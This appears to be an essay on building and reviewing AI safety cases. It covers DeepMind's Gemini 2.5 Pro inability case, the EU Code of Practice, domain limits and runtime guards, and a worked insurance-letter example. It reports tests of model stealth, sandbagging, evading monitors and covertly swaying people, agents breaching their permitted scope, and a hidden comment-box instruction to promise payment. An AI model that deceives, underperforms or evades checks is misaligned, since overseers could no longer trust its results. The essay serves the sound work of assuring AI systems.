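Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case, roughly four person-months in total. One of them was Bloomfield, who developed the method they used, Assurance 2.0, with Rushby. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top-level claim beforehand and to invite comments on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. Two later split the argument between them, listed defeaters and criticised each other's lists.

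DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model has to notice that its settings prevent it from finishing a task, and then change them. The other two involve repairing a tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests. The correction that Kaur applied to families of similar prompts gives a similar count. If the nine results were perfectly correlated, they would count as one independent test, and the whole suite as three. With a correlation of 0.5, the suite would count as 3.8.

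The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover up its own subversive actions, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. A third test was a long strategic task, which a model could fail because of poor planning as easily as a lack of stealth. The reviewers counted the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

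They judged that there was moderate support for the narrow claims about the tasks and weak support for the claims about deployment. They gave no figures because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlap.

The same results can support the two claims to very different degrees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the ability fails the suite with probability 0.95. A model that can do what the tests require might still fail with probability 0.3, because of poor prompting or deliberate underperformance. Failure then scores 0.52 on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure as evidence for the narrow claim. A model whose awareness depends on things the tests leave out might fail with probability 0.7, in which case failure would score only 0.15 as evidence for the claim about deployment.

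The reviewers described the deployed system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers, and concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. A deployed model could learn about its situation from its instructions, documents it retrieves or notes it kept in earlier sessions. Most of the awareness tests ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness building up over time.

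### An ability without a definition

DeepMind never explicitly defines "basic" situational awareness, but it names three components: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, being able to use those facts, and seeking new information. It does not argue that the tests cover all three.

Without a definition, there is no fixed list of items for calculating coverage. If the three components are the items, the suite covers one of them, because it mainly tests the use of facts, or perhaps two if searching logs counts as seeking information. If basic awareness means only noticing and removing obstacles in one's own settings, the same eleven tests cover it completely. If awareness that builds up over several sessions is a separate form, coverage falls again. Running more tests cannot show which figure is right, because the disagreement is about what belongs on the list.

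This also makes criticism hard to settle. If a reviewer proposes a twelfth test, neither the reviewer nor the developer can show whether the ability includes it. But with VerticalCAS, an outsider could check the list of required combinations and point out encounters that were wrongly left out.

Other terms are equally vague. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers supplied their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within the AI laboratory or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A test suite broad enough for a few research teams could be far too narrow for the whole company.

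### Does an inability claim need less coverage?

According to the review, DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters it lists, including the possibility that the tests were too hard or too specific. The company also made its evaluations public, so outsiders could examine them. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on release or meant it as research, and a research paper can reasonably leave problems open. But Barrett and colleagues assessed it as support for a deployment decision, which requires more than listing doubts, and they found no explanation of why the remaining risks were acceptable.

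A better defence is that inability claims need less coverage than other claims. If every route to severe harm requires a certain skill, and a model cannot manage an easy version of that skill even with plenty of help, testing every route is unnecessary. On this view, the similarity of the nine tests does not weaken the case, because repeated failure at one indispensable skill is better evidence than single failures at nine skills that a scheming model might not need.

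The reasoning is valid, but it has three conditions, and DeepMind's case does not establish any of them.

A model's lack of a skill rules out a behaviour only if the behaviour requires that skill. Barrett and colleagues argue that a deployment can supply what the model lacks, for example if the model's instructions describe the network it works in or someone gives it privileged credentials. The model can then use information and access that it could not have obtained itself.

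The tests also have to be easier than real scheming. DeepMind itself raises the possibility that they are harder, in which case a model could fail them and still be dangerous.

Finally, the developer has to elicit the model's best performance. DeepMind acknowledged that poor elicitation, deliberate underperformance or evaluation awareness could explain the model's failures, so the results are lower bounds on what the model can do. The reviewers found that DeepMind had taken no measures against deliberate underperformance.

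The evidence may also not hold for later models. A model might fail the awareness tests because it gives up too early or uses tools badly. Those weaknesses could hinder scheming today, which helps the developer's case, but companies try to improve persistence and tool use. DeepMind extended its case to immediate successors within four months. A successor with better persistence or tool use could pass the tests, and become more dangerous, without knowing anything more about its situation.

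A developer could meet the conditions more convincingly by giving the model the relevant facts and good tools, openly telling it to try, and training it on similar tasks. The developer should also confirm that a model known to have the skill passes the tests. If the target model still failed, a few tests might be enough to show that it lacked the skill. The claim that every route to harm requires the skill would still need its own support.

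### Listing hazards or discovering them

Barrett and colleagues did their own analysis of routes to harm and found several that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent broad access, a reviewer approves its change without noticing a risky setting, and the change brings down cloud services that airlines and hospitals rely on. More tests of awareness would not have revealed this route. DeepMind's text limits the argument to scheming, so the example mainly shows that the top-level claim is too broad.

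The reviewers also cite real accidents to show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

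How far can a developer list such hazards in advance? Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, consider a full list infeasible for AI, because new abilities and risks come to light only in tests that resemble deployment. After reviewing 112 studies, they propose a "discovery-driven" pattern for safety cases. Its top-level claim is that a system is safe for certain tasks in a stated context and under stated controls. Three arguments support the claim:

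- The controls work, for example by limiting what the system can access.
- Developers have explained and fixed the hazards that testing revealed.
- The failure rate after the fixes is below a threshold, within a stated statistical confidence.

The developer keeps looking for hazards after release and updates the case.

This pattern still requires coverage. Lee and colleagues require the evidence to emphasise "completeness of evaluation coverage", and they state elsewhere that confidence in a generalisation from tests depends on how well the tests cover the relevant conditions. Without a full list of hazards, completeness can only be judged against the stated context. Evaluators could perhaps list the conditions to test for a narrow application, such as answering questions about one company's products, but the context for a general-purpose model with open access includes nearly every possible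 use.

The pattern also gives no rule for when a developer has looked long enough for new kinds of misbehaviour. A safety case could set a threshold that the Good-Turing estimate of how often new conversations will show an unseen kind must fall below. The estimate would not measure severity, and a single rare kind could matter more than all the others.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues insist that safety management always begins by defining the system and its context and identifying the hazards. They say developers should then remove each hazard if they can, reduce its risk if they can't, and record the remaining risk, with a named party responsible for accepting it. A case that relied only on hazards found in late testing would be open to their objection that an absence of failures in testing is not enough.

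Their own example also has a completeness problem. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They present these as examples, but a real case would need to cover all the others, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

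The two approaches overlap. Lee and colleagues do not expect developers to list every hazard before operation, but they still want them to analyse each hazard they find, and both papers recommend maintaining the safety case after release. Using both methods would make sense, because an analyst can list a hazard that no test has triggered, such as the coding agent's unnoticed setting, and testers can find a hazard that no analyst thought of. Neither method can show that the combined list is complete, so a developer should limit the top-level claim to the hazards on it.

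### What the EU Code asks for

The EU has adopted a mixture of the two. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard for risk management that goes far beyond current industry practice.

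All signatories to the Code must start by considering four risks named in an appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces: weapons of the kinds in Feakins and colleagues' example, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for each risk they identify. Their evaluations must then include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Framework text that the evaluation organisation METR (2025) keyed to the Code includes the same requirement.

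The Code is much less specific about how broad the tests should be. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate". Evaluations must have external validity, meaning that their results can represent the model's behaviour outside the test. Under the Code's glossary, a developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is. The Code gives no measure of diversity, much as EASA asks for a "necessary" level of completeness without specifying one. Regulators could therefore disagree about whether the same eleven tests are diverse, depending on whether they consider the number of tests or their content.

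The Code's rules on elicitation are more demanding. Developers must reduce the risk that a model underperforms because of weak prompting or deception. They must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in use. These rules address two of the gaps in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, although DeepMind published that case two months before the Code appeared.

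The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these rules with practice at eight companies. One reported practice is to give the model five attempts at a task and count it as successful if any attempt passes. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Failing all five is therefore stronger evidence than failing once that the model cannot do the task, but repeated attempts do not widen the range of tasks tested.

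The Code gives regulators some means of checking breadth themselves. A developer's report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. Five samples might be enough to show that most tests in a suite are alike, but they are poor at revealing rarer problems. If the grader got one result in ten wrong, five random samples would include an error only 41 per cent of the time.

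In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI were more cautious. Both limited their conclusions about GPT-6 Astra to what their tests could support, so neither needed tests that covered everything the model might do.

### Comparing models instead of covering the domain

Another way to reduce testing is to claim only that a system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues do this for software that helps a government evaluate tenders, where experts often disagree and there is no correct score. They compared an AI system working with one human reviewer against two human reviewers on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency was 2.8 per cent with the AI and 3.0 per cent without it, and they conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better.

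The "slightly better" claim has little support. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Comparing the AI with a person avoids having to define a correct score, but a developer still has to show that the sample tenders resemble real ones and cover the work, including the unusual cases where the AI might do much worse than a person.

The EU Code has a similar exemption. A developer does not need independent external evaluations for a given risk if it can treat the model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also foresee no materially different risk scenarios and know of no differences that could materially increase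 the risk.

This is sensible for a weaker version of a well-tested model, but a benchmark may miss a way in which the new model is more dangerous. The reference model may also not have had a full assessment under the Code. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without one if the developer has enough information about it and no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the EU market by then.

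## Limiting the claim to a domain that can be tested

A developer does not have to list every situation a general-purpose model might encounter if they claim only that one system built on it behaves acceptably in one use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes giving AI systems of all kinds an operational design domain like a self-driving car's, with attributes such as the application and its users. It observes that most audits of algorithms examine general properties and ignore the conditions a system will run in.

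### Narrowing a deployment

Limiting a system to one task strengthens the completeness premise. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific function, engineers can predict its hazards from that function and the system's surroundings. The limit also lets developers remove some hazards. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can make such queries impossible. Limiting the task also strengthens the oracle premise, because it is easier to define an acceptable answer to one kind of request than to every kind.

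Structured inputs, such as menus and number fields, make the list of coverage items finite, so a reviewer can check whether it is complete. They also make uniformity more plausible, because inputs within the same item differ in fewer ways. A looser restriction is to have the model answer from documents that the system retrieves. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to leave less room for invented content, but the system may retrieve the wrong documents.

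Restricting the model's tools limits the damage a bad output can do, which shortens the list of hazards. Software has to enforce the restriction, because an instruction may not be enough. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives AI agents a security exercise and tells them which computers they may attack. Models of nearly equal skill differed significantly in how well they kept to those limits. Reviewing whole runs also revealed 331 violations that a check of final answers would have missed, because the agent had submitted no answer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) includes tools that accept only fixed types of input, independent approval steps and the ability to undo changes among the assurance mechanisms for AI that manages computer networks.

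Trained users mainly support the carry-over premise, because staff doing a known job send more predictable requests than the public does. They can also check each output before anyone acts on it. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely, so a developer who relies on these checks should plant errors in the outputs and measure how many the staff catch.

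The developer should also freeze the model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, mostly assumes models that do not learn during operation. If a model did learn during operation, the developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe.

### Trusting the model less

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assurance. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to assure the model itself through training, testing and built-in guardrails. From the "dependability" perspective, they trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs and intervene when necessary. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) summarises the choice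 as "safe AI" or "safe use of AI" and argues for the latter. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that real systems will combine both.

One of their examples is a drone that AI flies within a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it strays. The claim that the drone stays in its airspace then depends on these two guard systems, whose code engineers can read, trace to requirements and cover with tests, as they do for other aircraft software. A self-driving car is harder to guard this way, because a guard that protects pedestrians has to locate them, and usually only another learned system can do that.

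Finding and fixing faults can do little to make a system safer if it has many faults that each rarely cause a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have seen practically all of its faults. The developers of the second will have seen about 1 per cent, and fixing those would barely improve the failure rate. If a language model's faults are like those of the second system, a guard that blocks bad outputs whatever their cause is more useful than another round of repairs.

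A guardrail inside the model is a weaker protection because it shares the model's errors about the situation. A separate guard that also uses machine learning may still fail on the same inputs as the model. If their failures were independent, two components that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish independence.

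Guards also need a way to identify unacceptable outputs. When someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, a guard may be unable to distinguish help for a non-native speaker from help for a plagiarist. Narrowing the model's use can resolve this. For example, plagiarism is rarely a concern in a tool that only edits a company's own letters.

### Small domains and runtime checks

A single set of safety rules for a large domain has to allow for the worst conditions anywhere in it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, propose dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", small regions with strict boundaries and their own rules. They use the distance a car should keep from the car in front. If both travel at speed *v*, and we ignore any acceleration before the rear car brakes, the minimum distance is

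*d* = *v*ρ + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*),

where ρ is the rear car's response time, *b* its braking rate and *B* the front car's braking rate. Suppose *v* is 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car can brake at 6, it needs a gap of about 18 metres. If it is on ice and can brake only at 1, it needs 185 metres. A car that always allowed for ice would be safe, but few people would want it. With separate micro-ODDs for dry and icy roads, it can keep 18 metres on a dry road.

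Engineers can then try to prove that the car is safe within each region. But the car may still select the wrong region, and if it mistakes ice for a dry road, it leaves less than a tenth of the distance it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose an assured detector that recognises the current micro-ODD and selects a backup guard designed for it. They think this task may be simple enough to do without AI.

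A detector can also check whether the system is still inside its domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that such monitoring is necessary because engineers cannot be certain where a vehicle's domain ends. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Once an agent leaves its domain, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses and a fallback begins. The domain can be limited by what the system is permitted to do as well as what it is physically able to do. For example, a robot may be able to drive down a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours.

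For a system that answers requests, the fallback might be to pass the request to a person. The model can also stop when it is uncertain. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that an instruction to quit when appropriate made agents substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. This is a useful addition to a domain check, but it depends on the model detecting the problem.

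With a domain check, the chance of an unacceptable result has two parts:

P(unacceptable) ≤ P(failure | inside the domain) + P(outside the domain and unnoticed).

Tests inside the domain can limit only the first part, so the developer needs separate evidence about how often inputs fall outside the domain and how often the check misses them.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, also starts from the whole system but gives the model its own safety argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. At the top level of the template is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risks. Below that, a system argument makes separate claims about safety inside and outside the defined operating context. The system argument depends on arguments about the models in the system,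 with one pattern for purpose-built models and another for general-purpose models.

The template links each hazard to something developers can measure. For example, one model recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose are dangerous. Clinicians made them in 3 per cent of cases, while the model recommended them in 35 per cent. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised sudden changes during training, the model's rate fell to 8 per cent. This gives a reviewer a specific hazard and a number to question, but it does not show that the model would be safe for patients.

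For a general-purpose model, the developer argues, for each dangerous capability, either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues consider this necessary because some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining oversight, is worrying in any context. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, then assess safety once the context is known.

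This part of the template raises the same difficulty as the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, where DeepMind had to show that a few tasks represented a whole ability. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and call for case studies. Most of their examples are narrow systems. The one about a general-purpose model describes an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which jailbreaks could get the model to help with harmful requests.

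The more a system lets a model do, the more its safety case needs an argument about the model's general capabilities. If the model can only draft letters, and software and staff check each one, its hidden abilities can do limited damage. An agent with broad access to a company's computers might find a way around its safeguards, so its developer would need much stronger evidence about the model itself.

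### Replies to insurance forms

Suppose an insurer uses a language model only to draft letters explaining decisions that staff have already made on home insurance claims. Customers use one of four forms, for fire, flood, theft or storm damage. Each form consists of menus, dates and a list of items from a catalogue, with no space for comments. Ordinary software removes names and addresses before the form reaches the model and puts them back afterwards.

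**Coverage items.** There are four forms, three types of policy, two languages and five possible decisions (pay in full, pay in part, refuse, ask for documents or send an inspector), and a claim may be on time or late. That makes 240 combinations. The insurer never pays late claims, which rules out 48 combinations, and it tests all of the remaining 192. Because the lists of damaged items vary widely within each combination, it also tests 30,000 past claims, drawn at random from those not used to develop the system.

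**Oracle.** A letter is wrong if it misstates the decision, a sum of money, a deadline or a policy term, or promises something the insurer has not agreed to. Software compares the sums and dates with the insurer's records, and people judge the rest. At two minutes a letter, reading 30,000 letters takes 1,000 hours, which is expensive but possible.

Before the model runs, a short conventional program checks that the form is a known version, the combination is one of the 192, and the sums and number of items are within the tested ranges. It also checks that the model and its instructions have not changed since the tests. If any check fails, a member of staff writes the letter.

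If all the tested letters are right, we can use the rule of three to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model gets at most 1 in 10,000 letters wrong when it drafts them for claims that pass the domain check. This assumes that the mix of claims stays the same. If a bad winter makes some kinds of claim up to ten times as common, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the insurer adds a box to the form that asks, "Is there anything else we should know?"

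| Premise | Without the comment box | With the comment box |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A reviewer can check the 192 combinations | Fails, because customers can write anything |
| Exercise | The tests include every combination | Coverage is still 100 per cent |
| Oracle | Software checks figures and people judge wording | People must also judge how the letter deals with the comment |
| Uniformity | Random sampling replaces it | The old sample contains no comments |
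| Carry-over | Real forms resemble the test forms | Real forms contain text that the test forms lacked |

Completeness fails first, and that failure causes the other problems. A customer might use the text box to ask for legal advice, mention thoughts of suicide or instruct the model to promise payment. The domain check would accept a form containing any of these, because every other field is valid.

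Part of the assurance still holds if the software also checks each letter against the insurer's records before sending it. If a hidden instruction leads the model to promise £20,000, the software will block the letter because that sum is not in the records, provided it recognises every way of writing a sum. This works even if the tests never included such an instruction. But the software cannot check whether the letter responds properly to a customer in distress.

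The simplest fix is to send every form with a comment to a member of staff, so that the domain check only has to test whether the comment box is empty. But if 30 per cent of customers write a comment, the insurer loses the model's help with 30 per cent of claims.

### When the domain check is a learned model

The insurer could keep those claims by having a second language model decide which comments are harmless, but the domain check would then have the same weakness as the system it protects. The problem also arises in driving, where *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) considers using models that interpret images and text to recognise the conditions around a vehicle.

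*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models keep to an assigned purpose. Each model received the instructions for 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper, and for each one was sent questions outside that assistant's purpose, some of them disguised as relevant. Llama-3.3, an open model, refused 70 per cent of the plain questions but only 4 per cent of the disguised ones. Among the leading closed models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99 per cent of the disguised questions, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95 per cent and GPT-5 refused 63 per cent. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a developer has to measure how well a model refuses such questions rather than assume that a capable model will do it well.

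Even a good learned check can miss enough forms to account for most of the final failure rate. Suppose 2 per cent of the insurer's forms contain a comment outside the domain, and the check misses 1 per cent of those. Then one form in 5,000 reaches the model from outside the tested domain, which is twice the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the insurer established inside it. The model will still write good letters for some of those forms, but the insurer has no evidence of how many.

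A learned check can support a "rarely" claim if the developer measures its errors on realistic inputs and includes them in the total. It cannot support a "will not" claim or a claim about deliberate attackers. Being stricter can also mean refusing more legitimate questions. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder to follow the original instructions, the share of disguised questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused rose from 37 to 94 per cent, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 97 to 57 per cent.

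A mistake can also make later ones more likely. In tests of a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69 per cent of disguised questions at the start of a conversation but only 3 per cent after it had answered one. A developer should therefore run the domain check on each request without the earlier conversation, though the check may miss a harmful request spread over several messages.

### Stretched uses and lost value

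Users may push a system beyond its intended use without meaning harm. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests models that build AI agents for a client. In some tests, the client adds a requirement as if it were minor and already part of the job. The models pointed out the trade-off in two cases and silently took on the extra work in three. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that a developer should not rely on the model to object when its task grows.

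Restrictions in the software are a better defence, because staff cannot paste a customer's email into a form that accepts only menu choices. Developers can also watch for gradual changes by measuring at runtime whether the smaller claims in a safety case still hold. Bloomfield and Rushby call these measurements safety performance indicators. The insurer could track how many forms the domain check rejects and how many letters staff rewrite. If rejections rose from 2 to 10 per cent of forms, people would probably be using the system for something new, and the insurer could investigate before a serious failure.

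A more basic objection is that these restrictions remove the reason for using a general-purpose model. If the model saw only which of the 192 combinations applied, the insurer could instead have people write and check 192 letters once. The model is useful because it can handle the variation within each combination, such as the lists of damaged items, but the insurer needs the uniformity premise or a large random sample to cover that variation.

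Current deployments suggest a narrow use can still be valuable. Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (2025) reports that the US insurer Allstate gave an AI tool to all 14,000 staff who investigate claims, and uses AI to remove jargon from 50,000 customer messages a day. If those staff send all the messages, each sends fewer than four a day on average, so a person could check every one. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) reports the chief executive as saying that AI-written emails had led to better outcomes and reduced the need for new hires. Tangermann, in *Claim Denied*, quotes Allstate's chief information officer as saying that claims agents still check the emails for accuracy, although the company's press office disputed the newspaper report in which the quotation first appeared. These are the company's own accounts,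 and because none gives an error rate, they are better evidence that the tool is useful than that it is safe.

Regulators may also find a narrow claim easier to assess. Adelard recommends that nuclear operators analyse the whole system containing the AI before looking for hazards in the AI component. This advice to the regulator is not yet a rule, but it would let an operator argue that one use is safe without first settling whether the model is safe in general.

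A developer can also start with a small domain and extend it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which the first claim covers only a limited period with few copies of the system in use. If no failures occur, that experience supports a claim about a longer period or more copies. Allstate similarly had 50 employees test its tool before giving it to 14,000. The method requires good prior reasons for confidence and future use that resembles past use. A year of good letters about home insurance would therefore support giving the tool to more home insurance staff, but the insurer would need new tests before using it for car insurance.
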